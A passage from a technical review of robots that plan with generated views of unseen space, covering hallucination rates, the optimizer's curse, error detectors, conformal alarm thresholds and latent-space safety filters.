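In another way the test is easy, because Zhu and colleagues chose camera positions so that the input photographs covered more than 85% of each target view. The generator mostly had to redraw things it had been shown from another angle, and it still missed or misplaced over two-fifths of the objects. It would have far less information about a corridor behind a wall.

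Missing an obstacle is usually the worse mistake, but imagining a doorway that doesn't exist could be just as dangerous if it led a robot into a dead end in a burning building.

### Planners pick the errors that flatter a plan

Many planners generate an outcome for each of several plans, score the outcomes and choose the plan with the highest score. This favours plans whose scores are too high. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then too high by about 1.54 on average, even though the average error for any plan chosen in advance is zero. With a hundred plans, the highest score is too high by about 2.5 on average. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

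If the plans really are equally good, the chosen plan turns out worse than predicted, but the robot loses nothing by choosing it. The danger comes when the model's scores are more accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose one route stays in observed space and has a true value of 0, which the model scores exactly. Ten other routes pass through unseen space, and each has a true value of −1 and the same random error as before. About 82% of the time, error will raise the score of at least one of the ten above 0, so the planner will usually choose a worse route.

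Scoring the chosen plan again with newly generated views helps with random errors, because the new errors didn't influence the choice, but it doesn't correct errors the model makes consistently. A generator trained on few examples of blocked corridors will again overrate a route through one. If it overrates every moving plan by the same amount, it will still rank those plans correctly against each other, but it will score them all too high relative to stopping, so the agent may move when it should stop.

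### Attractive pictures and successful actions

How much these problems matter depends on the task. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of image and video generators inside a planning loop, using only simulated environments. An agent proposes several plans, the generator produces a view or video of each outcome, and a scoring program picks a plan. The agent then acts, observes what really happened and starts again.

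World models clearly helped agents recognize objects and find places. In 551 trials of recognizing objects that were partly hidden or seen from odd angles, success rose from 50.27% without a world model to 62.61% with the video generator Wan2.1 after extra training. In 144 trials of finding the place shown in a photograph, the same generator raised success from 35.42% to 45.14%.

The benefit was much smaller when a robot arm had to handle objects. The best generator raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 trials, and generators without extra training gave no improvement. With a weaker controller, a world model raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%, which is only about what the stronger controller achieved without imagined views.

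Zhang and colleagues also compared success with image quality, which they scored using programs trained to predict what people find attractive and well made. Good-looking images didn't guarantee success. A measure they call controllability was a better guide. It compares the predicted view with the view the agent would actually get after the same action, so it falls if the generator ignores the action or draws the wrong room.

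Extra training on recorded actions and the views that followed them raised Wan2.1's results from 58.26% to 62.61% in object recognition and from 38.19% to 45.14% in navigation. Without good control, a generator in an unfamiliar place may produce what its training videos usually showed, or fail to follow the command. If the command is "turn left" but the generated view continues straight ahead, the planner judges the left turn by what lies in front of the robot.

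Raising the average number of simulated futures per trial from 3 to 11 also increased one generator's success in object recognition from 53.36% to 60.98%. A wider search is more likely to include a good plan, and in this task that benefit outweighed the harm from the optimizer's curse. A poor choice here usually adds a few steps to the agent's path. We can't tell from the reported success rates and path lengths whether a wider search would also find more plans that look safe but end in a collision.

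### How often imagination helps

*When and How Much to Imagine* looked at a vision-language model's individual answers to multiple-choice questions about space and movement, based on real photographs. The model answered each question once from the photographs alone and once with views generated by the MindJourney method.

The model already had the right answer in 54% of cases, so imagination was unnecessary. Imagination helped in 14%, and in the remaining 32% the answer after imagining was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 62.0% to 66.6%. If the model had used imagination only where it led to a correct answer, accuracy would have been 75.3%.

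These three accuracy figures also show how often imagination made a correct answer wrong. They correspond to 93, 100 and 113 correct answers on the test's 150 questions, so imagination corrected 20 answers and spoiled 13. Some of those changes may be chance, since language models don't always give the same answer twice. But the gain of 4.6 points is the net result of many changes in both directions, and for a robot the 13 spoiled answers could matter more than the 20 corrected ones.

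The researchers warn against blaming every wrong answer on an inaccurate generated view, and their data don't separate the possible causes. The generator may have drawn the scene badly, as in one example where a white table relevant to the question disappeared. The chosen viewpoint may have shown nothing useful, or the model may have misread an accurate view.

They then built a gate, a model that decides before each answer whether to generate views. It makes five proposals, each either to skip imagination or to follow a path of up to six small movements (9-degree turns or 25-centimetre steps). If most of them propose a path, the generator produces the views along each one, a language model scores each set of views from 0 to 9 for usefulness, and only the highest-scoring set goes to the model that answers the question.

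One version of the gate learned by trial and error. It earned one point when the final answer was correct, lost 0.1 for each imagined movement, and lost 0.5 if it skipped imagination and the answer was wrong. The table gives results with GPT-4o answering the questions.

| Method | Correct answers | Generator calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| No imagination | 60.3% | 0 |
| Imagination on every question | 69.3% | 12.34 |
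| Gate before training | 71.3% | 1.81 |
| Gate after training | 77.3% | 3.03 |

The trained gate still chose to imagine on 92% of questions, so most of its advantage over constant imagination came from asking for fewer and better-chosen views rather than from abstaining. Using the same proposed paths, a gate that skipped at exactly the right times would have reached 88.0%. The trained gate fell short of that by about 16 questions, on which it made the wrong choice and lost a correct answer. The differences between the gates are small in absolute terms, since six points is nine questions, and the researchers report no confidence intervals for these comparisons.

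One reason to be careful about using this gate on a robot is that its scoring step has the same weakness as the planner above. The scoring instructions favour sharp, coherent views that reveal missing evidence, but the scorer has no true view to compare them with, so a convincing hallucination can get the highest score.

The gate also has only two options, to imagine or to answer immediately. The penalty for wrongly skipping imagination pushed it toward imagining when unsure, and without that penalty accuracy fell to 62.67%. This makes sense in a quiz, where the model has to answer, but a robot unsure about a blind corner should also be able to stop or go and look.

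The test also provides little evidence about hidden places. When the researchers sorted the model's mistakes by hand, only 15.2% involved something out of view or blocked from sight. The largest group, 42.4%, involved working out how a visible scene would look from someone else's position. When they tried the gate in a navigation task, success rose only from 36.0% to 37.5%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What if?*, point out that SVC, the generator the gate used, fails in corners and places blocked from view. They also built a collection of 15,800 panoramic videos along short paths through real scenes, with 158,000 questions about what someone would meet on the way. In these tests, however, imagined videos substantially improved the answers, and the answers tended to be better with generators that predicted the videos better.

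This is good evidence that an agent can learn something useful about a path without walking it. But a route planner with the full map produced the robot paths, so they included no blocked routes. GenEx's training videos didn't include any either.

### Accurate predictions, poor decisions

Better generators would fix only some of these errors. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that planning with a world model also depends on exploration, search and a well-specified goal, so failures don't always come from wrong predictions.

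In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving each agent an exact copy of its environment, which removed prediction errors. The agent could try an action in the copy and see the result before deciding whether to take that action for real. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, Sokoban, navigating through rooms and moving objects with a robot arm.

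Of the nine vision-language models tested, six did worse on average with the copy, one did the same and two did slightly better. The table shows five of the nine.

| Model | Success without the copy | Success with the copy | Share of trials in which it used the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
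| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | almost 100% |

When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate each action before taking it, average success fell in every task. They sorted the failures by cause with GPT-4o's help. Agents often got stuck simulating repeatedly without making progress. Others misread the simulated outcome or lost track of the goal. The set-up may have contributed, because each agent kept simulated and real events in a single history and had to track which moves it had only simulated.

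Agents that simulated more succeeded less often, but this may be because agents simulate more when a task is hard. The forced condition is better evidence of simulation's effect, because the researchers decided when the agent simulated.

Accurate foresight can help a capable agent. With it, GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and only two, both from the GPT-5 family, improved on average, so newer models may do better still. But the experiment shows that an accurate world model is not enough to make an agent act well.

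Qian and colleagues also gave the models a video generator for answering questions about pictures, and scores barely changed. Most of the models hardly used it (GPT-5 never did, and GPT-4o did in about 0.2% of cases), so this result doesn't show that generated views are harmless.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar split between models that had to use the same generator. On MMSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from several photographs, Gemini-3-Flash's score rose from 45.4% to 49.5%, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 29.8% to 28.6%, and from 36.8% to 27.6% on a second test, MindCube.

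They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to choose when to imagine, and it scored 38.8% on MMSI-Bench and 42.7% on MindCube. On questions about relative position, about half the gain came from training on spatial problems rather than from imagination. The model scored 30.8% on these questions before training, 36.4% after training with imagination switched off, and 42.3% when it could choose to imagine.

Teaching the model to imagine selectively was hard. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded it only for cases where imagining beat a direct answer, it used the generator in 4.9% of attempts. When they instead gave it a small bonus for each use, it used the generator in 98.1%. They trained the best version with the bonus first and added the comparison later, and it used the generator in 61.5%.

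### Pictures that confirm a wrong guess

Zhu and colleagues describe a failure in which a model was given two photographs of a laundry room and had to work out how to move from the second camera position to the first. Its initial guess, "forward", was wrong. It then used the generator to produce a view 1.5 metres ahead of the second position. According to the model's written reasoning, this view contained the door, exit sign and bin from the first photograph. The model treated this as confirmation and answered "forward".

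The generator had received both photographs, so it may have copied those objects into the place where the request implied they should be. The picture matched the guess because the guess had helped produce it. A request to show a robot at a corner the view "after driving forward into the corridor" carries the same risk, because it assumes the robot can drive forward.

Zhu and colleagues list other kinds of failure but don't say how common each is. Sometimes the requested view can't settle the question, for example because the turn leaves the object out of sight. Sometimes the generated view is useful, but the model doesn't use it, confuses it with a real photograph or loses track of which way the imagined camera moved. The model may also give a generated view more weight than reliable evidence in the original photographs.

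Qian and colleagues found that their agents also sought confirmation, tending to form one guess and use the generator to check it. This can catch an implausible guess but can also strengthen a wrong one. The researchers suggest having the agent propose several explanations, simulate each and keep the one that best fits its observations.

This would help in the laundry room, where the two real photographs contain enough information to rule out wrong answers. It would help less at the hospital corner, where the visible part of the scene may look the same with or without a bed.

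### Deliberate manipulation

People can also cause these errors on purpose. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) surveys more than 500 papers on attacks and defences for robots and other systems that act in the physical world. Attackers may alter what a sensor records, corrupt the data a model learns from, or interfere with its reasoning and planning. Early errors can spread to every later stage, so a misread object may lead to an unsafe plan and then a dangerous movement. An imagination-augmented policy adds another stage that these errors can affect, because its generator builds the view of the unseen space from the same camera images. Even 3,000 safe passes around ordinary corners are very weak evidence that a robot would be safe at a corner someone has arranged to mislead it.

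## Detecting a wrong prediction before the region is seen

In the experiments above, researchers could find errors by comparing generated views with true ones. A robot at a blind corner doesn't have the true view yet, so any warning must come from what it has already recorded, the action it is considering, the generated view, and the generator's internal workings. Several groups have used this information to compute warning scores, and a high score should mean that the prediction is probably wrong.

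Many papers on detecting wrong predictions report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

### Disagreement between models

A common method is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ, which is called ensemble disagreement. The models learn much the same thing where there is plenty of data, but their predictions usually spread out where there is little, because nothing in the training forces them to agree.

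Suppose each of $K$ models predicts the next latent state as a bell curve $p_k$. The width of the curve represents aleatoric uncertainty. A score for epistemic uncertainty should ignore the width and respond only to differences between the models. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which is the entropy of the mixture of all the curves minus the average entropy of the individual ones:

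$$u=H_2\!\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k}p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k}H_2(p_k),\qquad H_2(p)=-\log\int p(z)^2\,dz.$$

Entropy here measures how spread out a distribution is. For two models that predict a position along a line, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres a distance $d$ apart, the formula reduces to

$$u=\log\frac{2}{1+e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}}.$$

If the centres coincide, $u$ is zero however wide the curves are. If they are a metre apart and each model expects a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, $u$ is about 0.69, the highest value possible in this example. If each model instead expects a standard deviation of a metre, the curves overlap heavily and $u$ is only 0.12. A score based only on the distance between the centres would be the same in the last two cases.

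Seo and colleagues tested the score on a simulated car whose 1,000 training trips never entered a forbidden zone. A safety monitor built on ensemble disagreement detected 95% of the unsafe states, while one that only checked whether the predicted state resembled the training data detected 56%. The second monitor missed more because a model given an unfamiliar starting state or action often predicts a familiar-looking result, so the check has to include the starting state and the action.

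Disagreement between the models does not reveal the bed at the hospital corner. If all the models have learned from the same videos that beds block 5% of corridors, they all predict a 5% chance of a blocked corridor, and $u$ is zero. By design, the formula leaves out uncertainty that the models share. A bell curve also poorly describes a corridor that is either empty or blocked, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail when there are several distinct outcomes.

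In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a different problem, in which the models agree on a wrong future. They studied the recurrent state space model, the latent-state design used in the Dreamer family of agents. When a model predicts a robot's own joint positions and speeds, errors typically build up over a long imagined sequence and the predictions become unstable, which disagreement between models can detect. In the latent models, imagined sequences could instead drift toward latent states that the training data supported well, even when the real environment would have gone somewhere else.

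For example, a robot might imagine driving into a smoke-filled corridor, a scene that is rare in its training data. Within a few steps, the latent state drifts toward that of a clear corridor. All the models were trained on plenty of clear corridors, so their predictions agree, and the warning score falls as the prediction goes wrong.

*Biased Dreams* reports that disagreement reliably measured uncertainty at individual steps but could stop tracking the error of the whole sequence. When the familiar states were also rewarding, the model overestimated how well the agent would do. A planner that picks the highest-scoring future would tend to pick these overestimated futures.

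A robot could guard against this by keeping the highest disagreement along an imagined path instead of the latest value. That would help if disagreement rose sharply at one step of the slide, but not if the slide consisted of many small steps with low disagreement. The finding also concerns one type of latent model, so it shows only that low disagreement can mislead.

### Confidence for each part of a picture

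Video generators often have billions of parameters, so training several copies is usually too expensive. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead adds one extra network to a single generator. The method, C3, takes the generator's internal features, the robot's action and, in its most flexible version, an error tolerance $\varepsilon$. For each small piece of the latent video, it outputs the probability $q$ that the piece is within that tolerance of the truth.

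The network learns from recorded robot videos, where the true outcome is available. If a piece is within the tolerance, $y=1$, and otherwise $y=0$. One version of the training uses the penalty $(q-y)^2$, known as the Brier score. If pieces of a certain kind are right a fraction $p$ of the time, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. The network therefore gets the lowest penalty by outputting the real frequency, and it gains nothing from exaggerating in either direction.

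Mei and colleagues turn these probabilities into a heat map over the picture. In one video, the generator invented a green object in the robot's gripper, and the heat map marked it as uncertain. In another, the map also marked the part of the scene hidden behind the robot's arm. This matters for unseen regions because a planner could use such a map to separate what the generator redrew from what it had to invent.

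Another test of C3 used a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. It covered 50 recorded movements, ten under each of five kinds of unfamiliar conditions: new background objects, different lighting, extra clutter, new target objects, and items such as a towel attached to the gripper. Calibration was measured by grouping the pieces of video by predicted confidence and comparing that confidence with the share that was right. The gap averaged about 10 percentage points and reached 17 in the worst group. Under extreme lighting, the generator recoloured the scene to look more like its training data, and C3 flagged the recoloured areas.

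This is a good result for unfamiliar conditions, but the hospital robot needs more accurate estimates. With the losses in the earlier example, it should stop whenever the chance of a bed is above 1%, and an error of 10 points could lead it to estimate that chance as 0% when it is actually 10%.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a score can pick out errors. If 95% of all pieces are right, a network that outputs 95% for every piece is perfectly calibrated but useless for detecting errors. Ideally, C3's confidence would have a correlation of −1 with the actual error. The correlation was −0.37 for a version trained with one fixed tolerance and −0.17 for the flexible version. Mei and colleagues also tried generating several videos and measuring how much they varied. This variation had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, slightly stronger than C3's −0.36 in the same comparison, but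 the repeated runs needed far more computation.

C3's theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only for data like its training data. In long videos, C3 can also stop flagging areas it had earlier flagged as uncertain, because the generator works from a limited number of past frames. When a robot imagines a long route, C3 could therefore flag a doorway as uncertain and, several seconds later in the video, assign high confidence to the room behind it.

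### Warning signs inside the generator

Some warnings need no extra network. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated tasks, including robot control, mazes and arcade games. The model compresses each frame into a latent code, predicts the next code from an action, and converts that prediction back into a picture.

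They found that each part of this process could fail. Given an unfamiliar maze, the compression stage could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. The prediction stage could generate what usually came next, regardless of the action. Over longer sequences, the model could generate impossible events, such as a ball returning to play after a player had scored.

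The three warning signals use calculations the model can already perform. The first is how much a predicted code changes when the model converts it into a picture and back. A code that matches no scene the model has learned to draw tends to come back altered. The second is how much the prediction still changes during the last steps of generation, when it should be settling. The third is how much the prediction varies when the model repeats it from different random starting noise, or "seeds".

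Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion. They then test whether the signals can detect when a prediction ignores the action and when a sequence is no more accurate than a frozen copy of the last real frame.

| Signal | AUROC, ignored action | AUROC, no better than a frozen frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip change | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability during generation | 0.868 | 0.939 |
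| Spread across seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

On about 9,000 sequences kept out of training, each signal also correlated at about −0.80 with the model's advantage over the frozen frame. These results are strong, but the amount of motion alone (bottom row of the table) identifies failed sequences almost as well as the signals do, probably because a frozen frame is very hard to beat when little in the scene moves. The signals offer a larger improvement over motion alone in detecting ignored actions.

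The AUROC test also seems to compare tasks rather than moments within a task. One of the baselines is the number of training frames for each task, which is the same for every sequence from that task, so it could not distinguish good moments from bad ones within a task. A robot needs a warning about the particular corner it is approaching, and a signal that separates easy environments from hard ones may not provide it.

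The spread across pictures generated from different random seeds comes closest to what an agent needs at a blind corner. Unlike ensemble disagreement, it responds to ambiguity, because a good generator will draw a bed in some pictures and leave it out of others when either is plausible. But a handful of pictures can easily all miss a rare hazard, and then the spread won't reveal it.

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. Errors clustered in situations that were rare in the training data, and the model improved a lot on ten unfamiliar tasks after training on as few as 50 new trajectories from each. This is good evidence that more data helps in mazes and games the model can go on to explore. But no amount of training on hospital video can show a model what is behind a particular wall today. Hansen and Wang list real robots and partly hidden environments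 as open questions.

### Checking whether a prediction is plausible

A detector can also learn what normally follows from the current state and flag predictions that don't fit. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) trains a network only on real transitions, adding random noise to a real next state and teaching the network to find the direction back toward the original. Given a generated next state, the network then produces a correction for each patch of the scene. Longer corrections mean the prediction is farther from any plausible next state. The combined squared length of the corrections is the warning score, and the individual corrections show which patches look wrong.

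In two simulated navigation environments, the method had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.69, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simpler method that fitted a single bell curve to valid states. Alrasheed and colleagues labelled the half of the test predictions with the larger errors as wrong, so these figures measure how well the score separates larger errors from smaller ones, but not how often it would catch a missing obstacle.

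The score ignores the robot's action. If the command is "turn left" but the generated view shows the robot going straight ahead, the score stays low because the view is still a plausible next state. To catch such errors, Alrasheed and colleagues checked whether the action could explain the change from one state to the next, but this check had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. The world model had used the action to make its prediction, so even its wrong predictions generally fitted the action.

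Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a scorer directly on a world model's past errors. They feed recorded robot actions into the world model and compare each generated eight-frame clip with what the cameras recorded. They combine four measures, covering visual features, depth, motion and image quality, into an error score between 0 and 1. The scorer learns to predict this score from the generated clip, the actions, the current image and the first image of the sequence, so once trained it doesn't need the real future frames.

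To test the scorer, people judged 18 of 50 generated clips of simulated tabletop tasks to be hallucinated. The scorer had an AUROC of 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.99. Image quality alone had an AUROC of 0.31, and its whole confidence interval was below 0.5. In this sample, the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the accurate ones. Systems that choose among imagined views by their sharpness, as the imagination gate in the previous section partly did, may therefore favour hallucinated views.

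The test was small, with fifty clips from the kind of tabletop task on which Chen and colleagues trained the policy. They also used the scorer to reduce the rewards a robot earned from unreliable clips during training, not to stop a moving robot. The results were mixed. With one fixed penalty strength, success after 200 training steps rose from 69.2% to 77.2% on one group of simulated tasks but fell from 64.0% to 61.6% on another, where a stronger penalty worked better.

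Both methods are suited to catching predictions that break a pattern, such as a carrot that appears from nowhere or a wall that dissolves. Most corridors are empty, so a plausibility check is likely to give a generated view of an empty corridor a low warning score even when the real corridor has a bed in it.

### Choosing when to raise the alarm

Designers need a threshold to turn a warning score into a decision. If it is too low, the robot stops at nearly every corner, and if it is too high, the alarm rarely sounds. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from examples that weren't used in training.

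The designers run the detector on $N$ familiar cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and a rate of 5%, this is $0.95\times100=95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The robot raises an alarm when a new score is higher.

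If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 95th smallest old score only if it lands in one of the top five places, a 5% chance. This holds for any score, even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or the detector is poor. The method requires at least 19 old cases, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

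The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of examples the designers might have collected. For nine in ten sets of 99 examples, the actual rate will be between about 2% and 9%. A robot that passes 200 familiar corners a day could therefore have from 4 to 18 false alarms a day. Collecting more examples would narrow the range.

Within one drive, a high score at one moment makes a high score at the next more likely, so the moments aren't independent examples. Seo and colleagues therefore calculate one score for each whole trajectory, set so that only a small fraction of its moments score higher. The guarantee then applies to new trajectories from the same source.

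The monitor's accuracy can depend heavily on its threshold. In the simulated car test, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the monitor recognized from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 raised that share only to 96% and reduced the share of safe states the monitor correctly accepted from 93% to 85%.

The guarantee limits only false alarms on familiar data, not how many wrong predictions go unnoticed. A detector that outputs random numbers would satisfy it, raising alarms on 5% of correct predictions and 5% of wrong ones.

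The number of errors a real detector would catch depends on how well its scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones. The studies above report this separation as AUROC, which we can convert into a rough detection rate by assuming that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Detector | AUROC | Wrong predictions caught at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, harder environment | 0.69 | about 17% |
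| MEND, easier environment | 0.80 | about 33% |
| HaWMPO's scorer | 0.94 | about 70% |

The assumption may not hold, so the true rates could be higher or lower. If it does hold, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would miss two errors out of three, which is much less reassuring than the AUROC sounds. Even the best of these detectors would miss about three in ten.

The designers could instead set the threshold to limit missed errors, which would be much closer to what safety requires. With scores from 99 wrong predictions, they would use the fifth smallest as the threshold, and at most 5% of new errors of the same kind would score below it. However, this requires 99 recorded errors that represent the ones the robot will meet, and it would not limit false alarms. Seo and colleagues calibrate on familiar data because they have no labelled examples of the unfamiliar situations they want to detect.

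The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a new kind of place, so a threshold calibrated in a working hospital may not work in a collapsed one. The alarm might sound constantly, or it might fail to sound because the latent state has drifted toward those of familiar corridors. Even on familiar data, as Seo and colleagues point out, a score below the threshold doesn't mean that the prediction is correct.

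### Two buildings that look the same from the doorway

Better detectors could improve on all these results, but they can't tell a right prediction from a wrong one when the robot's camera images are the same in both cases. Suppose two buildings look identical from the doorway, but the corridor beyond is empty in building A and blocked by a bed in building B. The robot's cameras record the same images in both, and from those images the generator produces a view of an empty corridor, which is right in A and wrong in B.

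Every score in this section is a calculation from the recorded images, the action, the trained models and perhaps some random noise. All of these are the same in the two buildings, so the chance of an alarm must be the same too:

$$P(\text{alarm}\mid A)=P(\text{alarm}\mid B).$$

No detector that uses only this view can distinguish the buildings, whatever its size or training. Alrasheed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about correcting predictions. They write that when an error leads from one valid future to another, the result is "indistinguishable from the truth".

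Suppose 1,000 doorways look the same, 50 of them have a bed behind them, and the generator shows an empty corridor every time. A detector that flags 5% of the doorways will catch two or three beds on average. To catch 45 of the 50, it has to flag 90% of the doorways, which means about 855 needless stops.

The argument applies only when the views match in every detail the detector can use. It rules out detecting an error that is plausible and leaves no trace in what the robot has recorded. If a bed casts a shadow on the floor, or if wards with a notice on the door usually have more beds in the corridor, a detector can learn to use that clue. The argument also doesn't rule out detecting a visible flaw in the generated view, such as a door that blends into the wall.

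In such a case, the best the model can do is give both buildings their correct probabilities, here 95% for the empty corridor and 5% for the blocked one. The Brier penalty pushes a model toward these numbers. With the losses from the earlier example, the robot should stop even though every alarm is silent, because the 5% chance of a bed is above its 1% limit. The silence doesn't help the robot tell which building it is in, so the chance is still 5%. A designer who lets the robot go ahead whenever the alarms are silent would repeat the mistake of counting an imagined view as a camera reading.

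Designers can check such probabilities, but only over many doorways. If the model is right, about 50 of every 1,000 doorways where it predicts a 5% chance of a bed should be blocked, though the count would usually fall between 37 and 63 by chance. Predictions low enough to let the robot go are harder to check. By the rule of three, confirming a rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 such doorways without a bed. Even if the real rate were 0.5%, 300 doorways would include at least one bed about 78% of the time, so the test would usually have to be longer.

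## Checking predictions against observation and overriding the agent

A warning prevents an accident only if it changes what the robot does. One way to ensure this is a safety filter, a controller that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to failure. The filter doesn't depend on the agent's task, so the same one can check actions from a delivery robot's planner, a cleaning program or a person with a joystick.

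### How close the robot will come to failure

Distance to the nearest obstacle is a poor measure of safety because it ignores speed. Suppose two robots are each 2 metres from a bed, and braking takes 1 metre per second off their speed at the start of every second. A robot moving at 2 metres per second slows to 1, covers a metre, and then stops a metre from the bed. A robot moving at 3 metres per second slows to 2 and hits the bed a second later, because it needs 3 metres to stop.

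Let $\ell(z)$ be the safety margin in latent state $z$, positive while the robot is safe and negative once it has failed. Here the margin is the distance to the bed, or minus the distance by which the robot overshoots it. The value $V(z)$ is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on, so a negative $V$ means that failure is unavoidable. Both robots have a margin of 2 now, but $V$ is 1 for the slower robot and −1 for the faster one.

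The lowest margin comes either now or later, and how low it gets later depends on the best available action $a$:

$$V(z_t)=\min\{\ell(z_t),\ \max_{a}V(z_{t+1})\}.$$

Engineers can solve this recursion almost exactly when a system has a few variables and known equations of motion, using a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Nobody can write down such equations for a camera image of a bag of sweets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore solved it approximately inside a world model. A classifier learns $\ell$ from images that people or a simulator have labelled as safe or failed. Trial and error in imagined sequences then produces $V$ and a fallback policy, with no further real accidents. For this stage they use a slightly different recursion,

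$$V(z_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t)+\gamma\min\{\ell(z_t),\ \max_a V(\hat z_{t+1})\},$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1, which makes repeated updates settle on a single answer.

When the agent proposes an action, the world model predicts the state it would lead to, and the filter applies a switching rule:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\text{the agent's action} & \text{if } V(\hat z_{t+1})>\delta,\\ \text{the fallback action} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

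The threshold $\delta$ is a small positive number that allows for errors. If $V$ is accurate, the agent keeps control until just before the last moment when the fallback could still prevent a failure. If $V$ is too high, the filter overrides the agent too late.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter reduced the number of runs with a toppled block from 18 to 10 out of 50, and the other 40 succeeded. In one failure, $V$ became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure only at step 28, after they had fallen. On a real arm, a deliberately poor policy for lifting an open bag of Skittles spilled some in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled some in 4 runs, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out.

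The same filter failed to prevent spills from bags of plain and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and have different weights. With the plain M&M's, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues point out that such a filter protects only against outcomes its world model can predict, so the training data must include failures. Their Skittles data included 150 recorded spills. A hospital would have to supply recordings of robots hitting beds, or a simulator that models such collisions accurately.

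### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

A world model trained on too few recorded failures can wrongly predict that a dangerous action leads to safety. Seo and colleagues trained one on images of a toy car that never entered one of two forbidden areas. When the model simulated the car driving into that area, the next generated frame showed the car somewhere else, in a safe place. The recursion for $V$ takes the highest value over all actions, so it favors actions whose safety the model overestimates, just as planners favor overestimated plans when they choose the one with the highest score.

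Their filter, UNISafe, counts high uncertainty as a failure. It replaces the margin with

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $u$ is the ensemble disagreement from the previous section, $\epsilon$ is its conformal threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. When $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the margin is negative however safe the imagined state looks. Because the recursion for $V$ uses this new margin, the filter also turns the robot back before it reaches an unfamiliar state from which it couldn't retreat.

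Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting positions.

| | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

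UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the earlier filter, but it replaced about five times as many actions. The cruder score, which doesn't separate randomness from lack of knowledge, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower on a real robot arm playing Jenga, and UNISafe again failed less often than the earlier filter.

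A robot that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure may be of little use in a collapsed building, where almost everything is unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it, conditions that most emergencies don't meet.

### Adjusting the threshold while the robot runs

Instead of avoiding everything unfamiliar, a filter could become more cautious when its own estimates turn out to be wrong. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, do this by changing the switching threshold during operation. Their method, ACoFi, calculates a value $Q(z_t,a_t)$ for each action, so that $V(z_t)=\max_a Q(z_t,a)$. After the robot has acted and received a new observation, the method computes a revised value $R_t$ from the new latent state. The score is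 the amount by which the first estimate was too optimistic:

$$s_t=\max\{Q(z_t,a_t)-R_t,\ 0\}.$$

If the first estimate was 3 and the revised one is 1, the score is 2. High scores raise the threshold the next action has to pass.

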